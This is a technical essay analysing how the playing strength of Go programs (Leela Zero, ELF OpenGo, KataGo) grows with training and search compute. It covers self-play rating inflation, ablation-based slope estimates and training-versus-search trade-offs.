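DeepMind never released the networks behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, so outsiders can't re-rate their checkpoints. Two later projects reproduced the method and published their networks. Gian-Carlo Pascutto launched Leela Zero in October 2017 and trained it on volunteers' computers. Facebook researchers trained ELF OpenGo for about two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. Anyone can play these networks against each other to check a self-play rating graph against games between versions from far apart in training.

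The plan for Leela Zero goes back to *Zero performance*, a post on a mailing list for Go programmers. It estimated that one ordinary machine would need about 1,700 years to repeat AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, at nine seconds per move for 29 million games of 200 moves. The post suggested sharing the work, but estimated that only about 10 people would join, or 80 with luck. Even 80 machines would have needed more than 20 years. By the summer of 2018 the volunteers had nevertheless produced 8.7 million games. They numbered their networks in order from LZ0, and moved from 15 blocks to 20 after LZ157 and later to 40.

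### ELF OpenGo's run

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used a network the same size as the one in AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run, and the same 1,600 visits per move. Training took 16 days and 1.5 million steps, produced about 20 million games, and used 88 GPU-years. The researchers took their final model from step 1.29 million, after about 75 GPU-years.

Each GPU played roughly one move per second, so the run produced about 2.8 billion moves, or 138 per game. At 1,600 visits per move, this comes to 4.4 trillion network evaluations and 7 × 10²² operations, nearly three times the compute of AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run. If the games averaged 200 moves, the total would be 10²³ operations.

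An earlier network, the prototype, played the matches against professionals. The team had trained it while still changing the code. Nobody can reproduce that run, but the prototype gave the later run a fixed opponent of known strength. It won all five games against each of Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan. The prototype had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, while the professionals had no time limit and would have earned a large bonus for winning. Most games lasted three to four hours. In some of them the prototype's estimate of its winning chances dropped suddenly, often a sign that it had misread a ladder, but the professionals couldn't keep the advantage.

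Tian and colleagues tracked the main run by its win rate against the prototype and two weaker versions, one at about advanced amateur level and one at about professional level. The run matched the prototype after roughly a million steps and was winning 60 per cent of games against it by the end. That is a gain of 70 Elo for 1.5 times the compute, or 120 per doubling. But the final model, taken at 1.29 million steps, was about 150 points stronger than the prototype, which gives 410 per doubling. Strength fluctuated widely between checkpoints, and the researchers chose the final model by its results, so selection accounts for part of the higher slope.

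The training schedule also makes this curve a poor guide to the gain from compute. The researchers cut the learning rate tenfold after 500,000 steps and again after a million. They judged that half as many steps at each rate would have given similar strength with half the compute. Continuing to two million steps at a still lower rate barely improved strength.

### How Leela Zero's ratings inflated

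Leela Zero's website rated random play at zero and added the measured gain each time a new network beat its predecessor. One player in the forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?* was puzzled that the total had reached 15,000 when AlphaGo Zero had finished near 5,000. The different zero points explain only part of this gap. Random play was rated between −4,000 and −3,000 on AlphaGo Zero's scale, so AlphaGo Zero had gained 8,200 to 9,200 points. Another player in the thread thought Leela Zero was probably about as strong as AlphaGo Master, which was weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

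A fixed opponent shows how large the error was. Leela Zero's volunteers repeatedly matched their newest network against the ELF prototype. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a forum thread that a player called chut started, Uberdude, the 4 dan who estimated the value of handicap stones, collected the results from May to August 2018:

| Leela Zero network | Rating on the project's graph | ELF's win rate against it | ELF's lead in Elo |
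|---|---|---|---|
| about LZ130 | 10,730 | 93% | 468 |
| LZ141 | 11,185 | 90% | 375 |
| LZ157 (last with 15 blocks) | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 |
| LZ159 (20 blocks) | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 |
| LZ172 (20 blocks) | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 |

Between LZ130 and LZ157, Leela Zero's rating on the project's graph rose by 1,076 points, 3.6 times the 300 points it gained against ELF. Uberdude compared LZ130 with LZ159 and concluded that the graph overstated progress about fivefold. From LZ157 to LZ172, the graph rose another 430 points, but Leela Zero gained only 22 against ELF, a gain that could easily be chance.

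The rule for accepting new networks caused much of this self-play inflation. As in AlphaGo Zero's training, a candidate had to win at least 55 per cent of a 400-game match against the current network, so every network that passed added at least 35 points to the graph. Another player in the thread, jlt, calculated that a candidate no stronger than the current network has about one chance in 39 of passing by luck. The project never adds failed candidates' results to the graph, so unlucky candidates don't cancel out the lucky ones. The 27 promotions from LZ130 to LZ157 added an average of 40 points each, equivalent to winning 56 per cent of games. The results against ELF suggest a true gain of about 11 points each, or 52 per cent.

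A second cause is that each new version is good at exploiting its relatives' mistakes, which would remain true even with unlimited test games. KataGo's ratings give an idea of the size of this effect. Four networks from its June 2019 run span 2,054 Elo on KataGo's project page, where the pool is mainly KataGo networks, but 1,352 in Wu's paper, where they are rated against Leela Zero and ELF. The project page uses 1,200 visits and the paper 1,600, which may explain some of the gap. Lucky promotions can't explain the difference, since both sets of ratings come from tens of thousands of games among many versions.

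Tian and colleagues found similar inflation in ELF's own training. When they added up the rating gaps between successive checkpoints, they got a higher total with checkpoints 25,000 steps apart than with checkpoints 50,000 steps apart, although the networks were the same. Neither rating curve showed a real loss of strength between 300,000 and 400,000 steps, which appeared when every checkpoint played every other.

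### Wu's re-rating of the Leela Zero networks

Wu re-rated the Leela Zero networks to compare them with KataGo. For the final version of the paper, he took about every fifth network from LZ30 to LZ225 and played about 45 games between each pair fewer than 35 versions apart. The pool also included KataGo and ELF networks, for a total of about 43,000 games at 1,600 visits per move. Because each network played several others, a lucky result against one predecessor has little effect on its rating.

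In the first version of the paper, from February 2019, Wu used the same approach with 800 visits and gave figures for five networks. He expressed compute as the equivalent number of evaluations by a network of 20 blocks and 256 channels. The slopes in the last column are calculated from his figures.

| Network | Evaluations (billions) | Games (millions) | Elo | Wu's rough human level | Elo per doubling since the previous row |
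|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ30 | 5.8 | 1.2 | −2,307 | beginner | – |
| LZ80 | 46 | 4.0 | −295 | strong club player | 673 |
| LZ105 | 85 | 5.3 | 259 | top amateur | 625 |
| LZ130 | 157 | 7.1 | 774 | strong professional or better | 582 |
| LZ157 | 346 | 8.7 | 1,073 | superhuman | 262 |

On Wu's scale, the gain from LZ130 to LZ157 is 299 points, compared with 300 in the matches against ELF. The agreement is partly luck, since the two sets of games used different search limits. It still makes the upper end of the scale fairly trustworthy, though there is no similar check for the lower end.

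LZ157 is 3,380 points above LZ30 on this scale. Wu did not rate random play, but on AlphaGo Zero's curve a 20 kyu beginner was between 2,100 and 4,650 points above it, depending on the conversion. Adding that gap would put LZ157 between 5,500 and 8,000 points above random play, compared with 11,806 on the project's graph.

Leela Zero gained about 670 Elo per doubling of training compute early on, 600 in the middle (LZ80 to LZ130) and 260 at the end. Even 260 is well above the 154 Jones found for Hex. But KataGo later matched LZ80 with about an eightieth of the compute, so Leela Zero started far below the best strength achievable with its compute, and much of its steep climb was catching up.

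These slopes also depend on measuring training in compute rather than games. Between LZ30 and LZ157, the number of games rose only sevenfold while compute rose sixtyfold, because the project moved to larger networks and changed the number of visits. The same ratings would rise by nearly 1,200 Elo per doubling of games.

### Errors in the slopes

Bugs slowed learning in the first 10 to 15 per cent of Leela Zero's run. The wasted compute is a larger share of the total for LZ30 than for LZ80, so it moves the two networks closer together on a logarithmic axis and makes the early slope too steep. If half the compute before LZ30 was wasted, the true early slope would be about 520 instead of 673. If the bugs lasted well beyond LZ30, they would make this slope too shallow. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, warns in a blog post caption that the graph is slightly unfair to Leela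 Zero at the very start and much too generous to it overall.

The late slope is too steep partly because, from about LZ132, the project also trained on games that the ELF prototype had played. Wu did not count the compute for these games, and the games probably also made the networks stronger. If the ELF games took as much compute as Leela Zero's own games over the same period, the slope from LZ130 to LZ157 would fall from 262 to about 170 Elo per doubling. The lower figure still leaves out the compute used to train ELF.

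The 15-block network probably lowered the gain from the last doubling of compute. Uberdude noted that its progress had levelled off by LZ157, and a larger network might have gained more. However, the switch to 20 blocks did not bring an immediate gain, and LZ159 did worse against ELF than LZ157 had.

Some of Leela Zero's training records are no longer online, so Wu filled the gaps by interpolation, which could make a segment too steep or too shallow. Wu also subtracted 20 per cent for positions that the search had already evaluated, but a constant discount doesn't affect the slope.

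The later networks' ratings should be read with more caution because Wu rated all the networks at equal visits. A visit takes 4.7 times as much compute with a network of 40 blocks and 256 channels as with LZ157, a difference of 2.2 doublings. Tian and colleagues found that doubling ELF's visits added about 200 Elo, so the extra playing compute could be worth more than 400 points. The 40-block part of the curve is therefore too steep as a measure of training alone.

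Wu's comparisons allow a rough estimate of the Elo gained per doubling after LZ157. KataGo's June 2019 run ended slightly above the final ELF model and near LZ200, with about a fiftieth of ELF's compute and a tenth of Leela Zero's. This implies that Leela Zero reached that level with about a fifth of ELF's compute, or 700 billion to 1 trillion evaluations after Wu's 20 per cent discount. LZ157 was 168 points behind the ELF prototype and so about 320 behind the final model. Leela Zero closed that gap in 1.0 to 1.5 doublings, gaining 200 to 310 Elo per doubling. The extra compute per visit could account for most or all of that gain.

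Leela Zero's smaller compute total may reflect its slower training schedule rather than a better method. ELF's GPUs took about an hour to finish a game, while the trainer produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes, so several versions often played parts of the same game and much of the data came from outdated networks. Leela Zero spread its games over years and had less of this problem. Two runs of the same algorithm can therefore need different amounts of compute to reach the same rating because one is completed in less time.

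## KataGo

KataGo matched ELF OpenGo in June 2019 with about a fiftieth of the compute. David Wu had first trained it for a week that February, on up to 35 V100 GPUs, and it ended close to the level of Leela Zero's LZ130. The June run restarted from random play and lasted 19 days. A third run, g170, followed from December 2019 to June 2020, and volunteers have been extending it since November 2020. Wu published networks from every stage of these runs, with ratings from large pools of games, so KataGo has the most detailed record of how a Go program's Elo grows with compute.

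### The 50-fold saving

The June run used an average of about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF's final model took about 74 GPU-years, 53 times as much. Wu estimates that KataGo reduced compute by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, and finds about the same factor by counting network evaluations weighted by network size. At the end of the run, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF, a lead of 69 Elo, with both sides using 1,600 visits per move.

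Leela Zero needed about ten times as much compute as KataGo to reach the same strength, a difference of 3.3 doublings. Wu considers this figure conservative because matches at equal visits favoured Leela Zero's larger networks.

KataGo varies the amount of search per move, one of several techniques that made its training more efficient. A self-play game provides only one result for training the value estimate, which favours playing many quick games, but the policy improves only if the search is deep enough to find better moves than the network's own. KataGo therefore searches deeply on a random quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, and trains only on the deeply searched positions.

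KataGo also improves exploration by forcing the search to give a few visits to moves it would otherwise ignore. If such a move turns out to be bad, KataGo removes the forced visits from the training data, so the policy doesn't learn to imitate them.

Wu also added global pooling to the network. The usual layers combine information only from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Global pooling summarises each channel over the whole board, using its average and maximum, and feeds the summary back to every point.

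The network also predicts the opponent's reply, the final score and the owner of each point at the end of the game, in addition to the winner and the next move. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction shows which corner, while the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. Some of the network's inputs are specific to Go, such as whether a ladder would capture a group.

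### The slope implied by removing one technique

Wu tested these techniques by training KataGo for about two days without each of them in turn. The tests measure the slope indirectly, because Wu reports the loss from each removal in both Elo and compute.

After 2.5 billion evaluations, counted in units of the 20-block network, the full program was rated 1,329. The version without global pooling was rated 1,153 after the same amount of compute, which was 1.6 times what the full program needed to reach that rating. The full program must therefore have passed 1,153 after about 1.56 billion evaluations and gained the next 176 points in log2(1.6), or 0.68, doublings, which is 260 Elo per doubling.

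The same calculation works for all six tests. Wu reports the compute factors, the Elo losses are differences between reported ratings, and the last two columns are calculated.

| Technique removed | Elo lost | Compute factor | Doublings | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced visits and their removal from the data | 53 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 165 |
| Varying the amount of search | 87 | 1.37 | 0.45 | 192 |
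| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 | 0.38 | 196 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 | 0.63 | 255 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 | 0.68 | 260 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 | 0.72 | 263 |

All six slopes describe the learning curve of the full program, at roughly the level of a strong professional. Each row compares the same end point with a different earlier point, so the rows are not independent measurements. The rating rises from each earlier point to the next, from 1,139 Elo at 1.52 billion evaluations to 1,276 at 2 billion, which suggests that the inference is sound.

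The slopes are lower for the techniques that mattered less because those rows cover only the last part of the curve. Taken literally, the figures imply that KataGo gained about 340 Elo per doubling between 1.52 and 2 billion evaluations, and 165 after that. But Wu describes the factors as approximate, and an error of up to 15 points in the smallest Elo loss could put the 165 figure between 118 and 211. KataGo had also just switched from 10 to 15 blocks, which could have disturbed the curve. The figure of 263 is the least sensitive to such errors because it covers the longest part of the curve.

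The six factors multiply to 9.1, or 3.2 of the 5.6 doublings that separate KataGo from ELF. Wu suspects that the techniques were worth more over the full run, because several were still becoming more effective when the two-day tests ended. KataGo also saved compute by starting with small networks. The run would have used about 1.55 times as much if a 20-block network had played all the same games. ELF's researchers thought they could have reached similar strength with half the training. These last two effects account for a factor of about three, leaving less than a factor of two for everything else.

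### Five months of g170

The g170 run used 28 GPUs for its first 14 days, 36 until day 38 and 46 from then until day 157. Multiplying days by GPUs gives the compute used up to any point. By day 15.5, for example, the run had used 14 × 28 + 1.5 × 36 = 446 GPU-days. KataGo's project page lists ratings at 1,200 visits per move for networks from throughout the run:

| Day | Network | Elo (printed) | GPU-days so far (calculated) | Elo per doubling of GPU-days |
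|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 blocks | −1,184 | 21 | – |
| 1.75 | 10 blocks | −280 | 49 | 740 |
| 7.5 | 15 blocks | 512 | 210 | 377 |
| 15.5 | 20 blocks | 959 | 446 | 411 |
| 38.5 | 20 blocks | 1,293 | 1,279 | 220 |
| 117 | 40 blocks | 1,687 | 4,890 | 204 |
| 157 | 40 blocks | 1,919 | 6,730 | 503 |

Between days 15.5 and 38.5, for instance, training compute grew by a factor of 2.87, or 1.52 doublings. KataGo gained 334 Elo over that period, or 220 per doubling.

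The slope falls from 740 to about 200 Elo per doubling of GPU-days, then jumps at the end of the run. Much of the fall comes from measuring compute in GPU-days. The small networks used early in the run left much of each GPU idle, so an early GPU-day contained far fewer arithmetic operations than a later one.

The operations can be estimated from the amount of training data. On average, one recorded position requires one deep search and three quick ones. That made 600 + 3 × 100 = 900 visits early in the run and 1,000 + 3 × 200 = 1,600 later. Wang and colleagues measured the operations per evaluation for each network, from 0.7 billion with 6 blocks to 33.4 billion with 40. They also quote Wu on when the search limits changed, which was between a quarter and a half of the way through the 15-block stage. Assuming that it was a third of the way through, and that the 40-block network generated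 all the games after day 38.5, the slopes become:

| Days | Doublings of GPU-days | Doublings of operations | Elo per doubling of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.75 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 365 |
| 1.75 to 7.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 244 |
| 7.5 to 15.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 267 |
| 15.5 to 38.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 192 |
| 38.5 to 117 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 204 |
| 117 to 157 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 492 |

The 20-block network performed about ten times as many operations per GPU-day as the 6-block one. When compute is measured in operations instead of GPU-days, the Elo gained per doubling falls by about half, rather than almost three-quarters, between the first day and day 117. Most of this smaller drop comes within the first two days.

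The totals behind this table are too high, because KataGo stores evaluations and reuses them when the search returns to a position. Wu told Wang and colleagues that this typically saves 20 to 50 per cent of the computation. The formula gives more than 5 billion evaluations for the first two days of the 2019 run, about twice Wu's count. The slopes are unaffected as long as the proportion saved stayed about the same throughout. The formula gives 5 × 10²² operations for all of g170, twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, but the true figure for g170 is probably closer to that estimate.

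### The 2019 run in two pools of opponents

The four networks from the 2019 run that have ratings in two pools, one of them shared with g170, show how much of the measured slope depends on the opponents:

| Days of the 2019 run | Doublings of operations | Elo per doubling, mainly KataGo opponents | Elo per doubling, Leela Zero and ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.75 | 2.4 | 282 | 179 |
| 1.75 to 7.5 | 3.8 | 212 | 138 |
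| 7.5 to 19 | 1.9 | 313 | 218 |

Against KataGo opponents, the slopes are similar to those of g170. The slopes of 282 before day 2 and 212 after it are also in or near the range of 165 to 263 from the tests with one technique removed, which Wu also rated in a pool of KataGo networks. The last slope is higher because Wu cut the learning rate tenfold on day 17.5. In GPU-days, counting only the GPUs that played games, the three slopes would be about 550, 315 and 410, so the 2019 run starts steeply, as g170 does.

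Every slope is about a third lower when measured against Leela Zero and ELF. The average over the whole 2019 run falls from 256 to 169 Elo per doubling of operations, which is close to the 154 that Jones measured in Hex. Self-play inflation is probably the main reason for the difference between the pools.

If g170's ratings are inflated to the same degree, its slopes before the final jump would be roughly 240, 160, 175, 125 and 135. No one has measured the inflation at the strength g170 reached after its first few weeks, so the correction is least certain for the last two figures. The project page warns that a network 400 points ahead might not win exactly ten games for every loss, and it only roughly estimates where Leela Zero's final network would stand on the same scale.

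Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, advises trusting only the Elo differences between networks within roughly 300 points of each other. All but one of the intervals in the tables span more than that.

### Larger networks, outside data and the late jump

All the g170 ratings compare networks at equal visits, but a visit takes about twice as much compute with a 40-block network as with a 20-block one. The project kept training its 20-block network on new games after larger networks had taken over self-play, so that network's progress shows the gain from training alone. Its rating rose from 1,293 to 1,529 between days 38.5 and 117, or 122 Elo per doubling of training compute, compared with 204 for the switch to 40 blocks. By day 117 the 40-block network was 158 points ahead at equal visits. Since doubling search speed may be worth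 around 150 to 250 Elo, the two networks would have been about equally strong with the same time per move.

The 20-block network was by then too small for the available compute, so 122 probably understates the slope of the compute frontier. The earlier, smaller networks could also still improve a lot after a larger one had become a better use of compute. KataGo replaced its 10-block network at a rating of −280, but a network of that size later reached 300 with three times as much data. The 15-block network went from 512 to 935 in the same way. These late gains came partly from games played by stronger networks, but they agree with what Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four.

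For the first 117 days, g170 used no outside data. The project then tried adding some, with mixed results. The 40-block network gained only 3 points between day 117 and day 145.5, while compute grew by a third of a doubling. The project next cut the learning rate by a factor of 3.5, and later by another factor of 2, and the rating rose from 1,690 to 1,919 in 11.5 days. Dividing that gain by the growth in compute over those days would give more than 1,900 Elo per doubling, but the project attributes the jump to the lower learning rate, not the outside data. Large training steps had been adding noise to the weights, which hid some of what the network had learned in the previous months.

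The table's slopes before the jump are therefore somewhat too low, and the last one is far too high. It is better to compare the final networks of the 2019 run and g170, because both runs ended with a learning rate cut. Their ratings were 908 and 1,919, a gain of 1,011 points over 3.7 doublings of compute, or 270 per doubling. But g170 also used better methods. According to the project page, it learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as the 2019 run, equivalent to another 0.6 to 1 doubling. Including this lowers the slope to between 213 and 234 points per doubling.

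The final 20-block network from g170 was rated 1,645. Comparing it with the 20-block network from 2019 gives 155 to 171 Elo per doubling, after the same allowance for better methods. Because both networks are the same size, neither has the advantage a larger network would have in matches at equal visits. The result is close to the 140 to 190 Elo per doubling from the ends of AlphaGo Zero's two runs. However, the KataGo figure comes from a pool of related networks, so the gain against unrelated opponents could be lower.

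### When KataGo became superhuman

Wu roughly rates KataGo as a strong professional when it finished with its 10-block network, on day 1.75 of the June 2019 run, and as superhuman by the end of the 15-block stage, on day 7.5. The February run helps narrow down when KataGo became superhuman, because it ended at what the project page describes as barely superhuman strength. The June run passed that level after about three and a half days, or slightly more than three according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. Interpolated ratings from the shared pool put g170 at the strong professional level after about two and a half days and at the 15-block level just after day 5.

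The estimates by Wang and colleagues imply that g170 passed the best human much later, on about day 29. Their older KataGo network was about as strong as the final network of the 2019 run. It was rated 4,395, and they attributed 834 of those points to extra search. That leaves 3,561 at 1,600 visits, which is 284 points below the best human of 2022.

This later date is probably too late. The estimate of 4,395 rests on an assumed minimum lead for ELF over the best human, so the true figure may be higher. The 834 points also come from games among KataGo networks. If they too are inflated by a third, the older network would be almost exactly level with the best human, and g170 would have reached that level around day 14. Wu's labels can't establish the date either, because no published matches against professionals support them. g170 could have become superhuman at almost any point between day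 2.5 and day 29, a period in which its compute in GPU-days grew by 3.7 doublings.

### The public run

Volunteers took over KataGo's training on 28 November 2020, starting from the strongest g170 networks. By November 2026 they had contributed 5.38 billion training positions from 106 million games, according to KataGo's training site. The total in the newest network's name is 6.53 billion positions, which appears to include the 1.23 billion from g170. By that count, the training data have grown 5.3-fold, or 2.4 doublings, since the end of g170.

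The site anchors its rating scale at random play, and one network trained on 1.57 billion positions was rated 13,227. Dividing that rating by the number of doublings since training began would give a meaningless average, because the rating includes thousands of points gained by early networks, where inflation is worst.

Wang and colleagues' matches give a rough estimate of the gain since g170. Their newest network had 40 blocks, like the best g170 network, and had trained on 2.90 billion positions. With 512 visits, it was 939 points ahead of the older 2019-level network, which used 1,600 visits. Raising the newer network's search to 1,600 visits would add roughly 240 to 390 points, for a total lead of 1,180 to 1,330. The final g170 network is about 1,010 points ahead of the same older network on the project's scale. The public run had therefore gained 170 to 320 points over 1.24 doublings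 of data, or 140 to 260 Elo per doubling.

The gain per doubling of compute is lower, because each new position takes more compute to produce. Volunteers' programs use 1,500 visits for deep searches and 250 for quick ones, up from 1,000 and 200, and self-play moved to a 60-block network in January 2022. Even with 40 blocks throughout, compute would have grown by about 1.8 doublings, so the gain was at most about 95 to 180 Elo per doubling. Wang and colleagues estimated that the newest network took at least 15,881 GPU-days, but they assumed that each position took the same compute as in g170, which gives only 1.24 doublings. All these figures combine ratings from different pools, and an error of 200 points would erase the lower estimate of the gain.

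Later progress came from both additional compute and better network designs. A new type of 18-block network arrived in 2023, followed by a larger one in 2024. Because the site also rates networks at equal visits, larger designs have an advantage there, but at least some of the improvement holds at equal time. PC_Screen reports in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that an 18-block network beat the strongest 40-block one by 65 to 35 in a 100-game match at one second per move. That score corresponds to a lead of 108 Elo, plus or minus about 70.

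In April 2026 the project began using a large network from outside contributors and the extra data used to train it. The biggest change came on 25 August 2026, when KataGo switched its self-play to transformers. A transformer lets each point on the board draw directly on information from every other point, whereas KataGo's older networks relied mostly on neighbouring points and global pooling. The developers describe transformers as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models, and reported in September that training problems were probably still holding them back. A rise in the rating graph after August therefore can't be read as the return on additional self-play.

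The public run has also kept its learning rate high for years, which could understate its strength, as it did in g170. The effect seems smaller here. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes a network that competitive users fine-tuned in late 2024 with much lower learning rates. In April 2025 that network was probably about as strong as the official networks or slightly stronger, whereas g170 gained 229 Elo points at the end of its run.

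KataGo now improves slowly from year to year, mainly because another doubling requires so much data. Volunteers added 7.7 million positions (by KataGo's count at the time) in one week earlier in 2026, before the switch to transformers, and 23.7 million in one week in November. Even at the November rate, doubling the total of 6.53 billion positions would take more than five years.

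## How search during play changes the measured gain

Silver and colleagues rated the 40-day AlphaGo Zero network at 3,055 Elo when it played the policy's first choice without searching, and at 5,185 when it searched for 5 seconds per move. The weights were the same, so the entire gap of 2,130 Elo came from compute used during play. Search took the program from slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion, to far stronger than any human. The training compute needed to reach a given human rank therefore depends on how much search the program may use.

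### Elo per doubling of visits

A search of one visit evaluates only the current position and plays the policy's highest-probability move, so the raw network counts as one visit. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds for 1,600 visits with its smaller network, and perhaps twice as long with the larger one. At those speeds, five seconds would allow 10,000 to 20,000 visits, which is 13 to 14 doublings from one visit. Each doubling of visits added 150 to 160 Elo on average.

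An average over that many doublings hides a lot of variation. Wang and colleagues report KataGo's gains at several search levels, and Braun tested one chess network at five levels. The last column below divides each gain by the number of doublings.

| Program | Visits per move | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 1 to 8 | 325 | 108 |
| KataGo | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 240 |
| KataGo (older network) | 1,600 to 80,000 | 834 | 148 |
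| Chess program | 1 to 100 | 798 | 120 |
| Chess program | 100 to 1,000 | 469 | 141 |
| Chess program | 1,000 to 10,000 | 189 | 57 |
| Chess program | 10,000 to 100,000 | 137 | 41 |

From 1 to 512 visits, KataGo gained 196 Elo per doubling on average. The first few visits add less, probably because such a small search can rarely override the policy's first choice. The figure for 80,000 visits is extrapolated, so it is the least certain. According to the KataGo project page, doubling a program's speed, which doubles its visits in the same time, is worth an estimated 150 to 250 Elo.

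Tian and colleagues measured the gain from doubling search in ELF OpenGo by playing the final network against itself, with one side using twice as many visits as the other. They repeated this at search limits from 800 to 25,600 visits. The side with more search won 80 to 90 per cent of games as White but only 55 to 75 per cent as Black. Its win rate as Black fell towards 50 per cent as the searches grew.

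Tian and colleagues suspect that White's 7.5-point compensation for moving second explains much of the difference between the two colours. If Black's win rate reached 50 per cent while White's stayed between 80 and 90, the average over both colours would be 65 to 70 per cent. The last doublings would then be worth about 110 to 150 Elo, compared with the 200 they give as typical.

A match between two copies of one network could exaggerate the benefit of search, because the copy with more visits searches nearly all the positions its opponent does and then searches further. To check this, the researchers also played the final network against the older prototype. Doubling the visits still added about 200 Elo.

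The gain from search falls much more sharply in chess. Part of the fall comes from draws, which made up 56 of the program's 100 games against the stronger opponent at 100,000 visits. The program also explored up to 16 lines at once in its largest searches, which saves time but makes each visit less useful.

In smaller games, more search soon stops helping. *AlphaDDA* (2021), a study of how to weaken AlphaZero programs to suit human opponents, reports that the rating of a fully trained Connect Four program rose quickly between 5 and 20 visits and barely changed beyond 40. The Othello program's rating levelled off at about 200 visits. In these games, a learning curve measured with hundreds of visits can therefore flatten while the raw network is still improving.

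### Computing power in older Go programs

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) report a much lower figure for Go, based on the history of computer Go. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo, or 74 per doubling. The gain for chess was almost the same, at 242 per tenfold increase. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had expected about 200.

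The historical figure for Go comes from a study that defines computing power as the speed of the machine that played the games. The figure measures neither the gain from training nor the gain from giving one program more search. Every checkpoint of AlphaGo Zero ran on the same type of machine, so its climb of more than 8,000 points from random play would be a vertical line on the study's graph.

The 104 observations also come from many programs since 1990. Newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines, so a regression on speed alone attributes some of the gain from better algorithms to hardware. Speed explains only 49 per cent of the variation in strength, and ratings typically differ from the fitted line by about 400 points.

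The rating scale may differ too. Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rank from its human opponents and the handicap stones, then converted ranks to ratings with the European Go Federation's scale. If they used the federation's usual 100 points per rank, 246 points equal about two and a half ranks. Under the newer European formula, gaining that many ranks equals about 140 Elo for a 10 kyu player and 280 for a 1 dan.

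### Trading training for search in Hex

Jones measured how well training compute replaces compute used during play. On the 9 by 9 Hex board, a program with ten times as much training compute could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the playing compute. This ratio held until the search was down to a single visit.

Programs of equal strength therefore lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

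log10(playing compute) = k − 1.18 × log10(training compute)

The number 1.18 is the logarithm of 15, and k is larger for stronger programs. As an example, take a program trained with 10¹⁴ operations that uses 64 visits per move. If the network stays the same size, these programs should all be equally strong:

| Training compute | Visits per move |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 960 |
| 10¹⁴ | 64 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4 |
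| 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often the program will play. If one evaluation takes 1.5 million operations, moving from the second row to the third takes 9 × 10¹⁴ more training operations and saves about 90 million operations per move. The savings equal the extra training compute after about ten million moves.

Jones was surprised that compute used during play and compute used in training could replace each other so smoothly. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that could arise. This is why, in the example, 90 million operations during a move can replace hundreds of trillions during training.

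The exchange rate also helps to separate the effects of training and playing compute within the Hex slope of 154 Elo per doubling. If the best network grew as fast as in Connect Four, each doubling of training compute would bring 0.62 doublings of playing compute at the same 64 visits. Let g be the Elo gained per doubling of playing compute. A doubling of training compute alone is then worth 1.18g, and

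1.18g + 0.62g = 154, and so g ≈ 86

By this estimate, doubling training compute adds about 100 Elo if playing compute stays fixed. The other 54 points come from the extra arithmetic that larger networks do per move. The split is approximate because the growth rate comes from another game.

Writers on language models have since cited this trade-off between training and inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Jones and a later study for the estimate that using ten times as much compute per task often improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much training compute. In Jones's Hex results, the equivalent increase in training compute is about 7 times.

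### One learning curve with three search limits

Search can raise every point on a learning curve equally, or it can raise some points more than others. Wang and colleagues plotted Elo against visits for several KataGo networks and got nearly parallel lines, so weak and strong networks gained about equally from search. In that case, more visits raise the whole curve but don't change the gain per doubling of training compute.

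In Braun's chess experiments, by contrast, more search widened the gap between networks. A compact network trained to imitate a larger one trailed it by 176 Elo when both used 25 visits, and by 258 when both used 250. If checkpoints from a training run behave similarly, the Elo gain per doubling of training compute would be almost 50% larger at 250 visits than at 25. Chess and Go may differ here, or an imitation may have weaknesses that an early checkpoint does not.

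KataGo's g170 run can illustrate how far the training requirement moves if the lines are parallel. The estimates by Wang and colleagues put a network from the level of the 2019 run at 3,561 on the goratings.org scale with 1,600 visits, which ties the run's ratings to human players. A new professional is at about 2,680 on that scale. Interpolating the gains from search gives about 1,200 Elo for 100 visits and 2,080 for 1,600. With fewer visits, the network itself has to be better by the difference:

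| Visits per move | Rating needed at 1,600 visits | When KataGo reached it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2,680 | about day 3 of g170 | 1 |
| 100 | 3,560 | about day 14 of g170 | 11 times as much |
| 1 | 4,760 | during the later public run | about 500 times as much |

One curve crosses the same human level at points about nine doublings apart, depending on the amount of search. The entries in the last two columns are calculations, and an error in the link to human ratings would shift all three dates. The ratios are somewhat more reliable, because if games among KataGo networks inflate the gains from search and training equally, correcting for this would shrink both gains and hardly change the number of doublings.

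The table also gives a rough trade-off between training and playing compute in Go. The day-3 network had 15 blocks and the later one had 40, so each evaluation by the later network took 4.7 times as much arithmetic. Going from 1,600 visits to 1 therefore cut playing compute about 340-fold, with 500 times as much training. At that rate, ten times as much training replaced eight or nine times as much playing compute, compared with 15 times in Hex.

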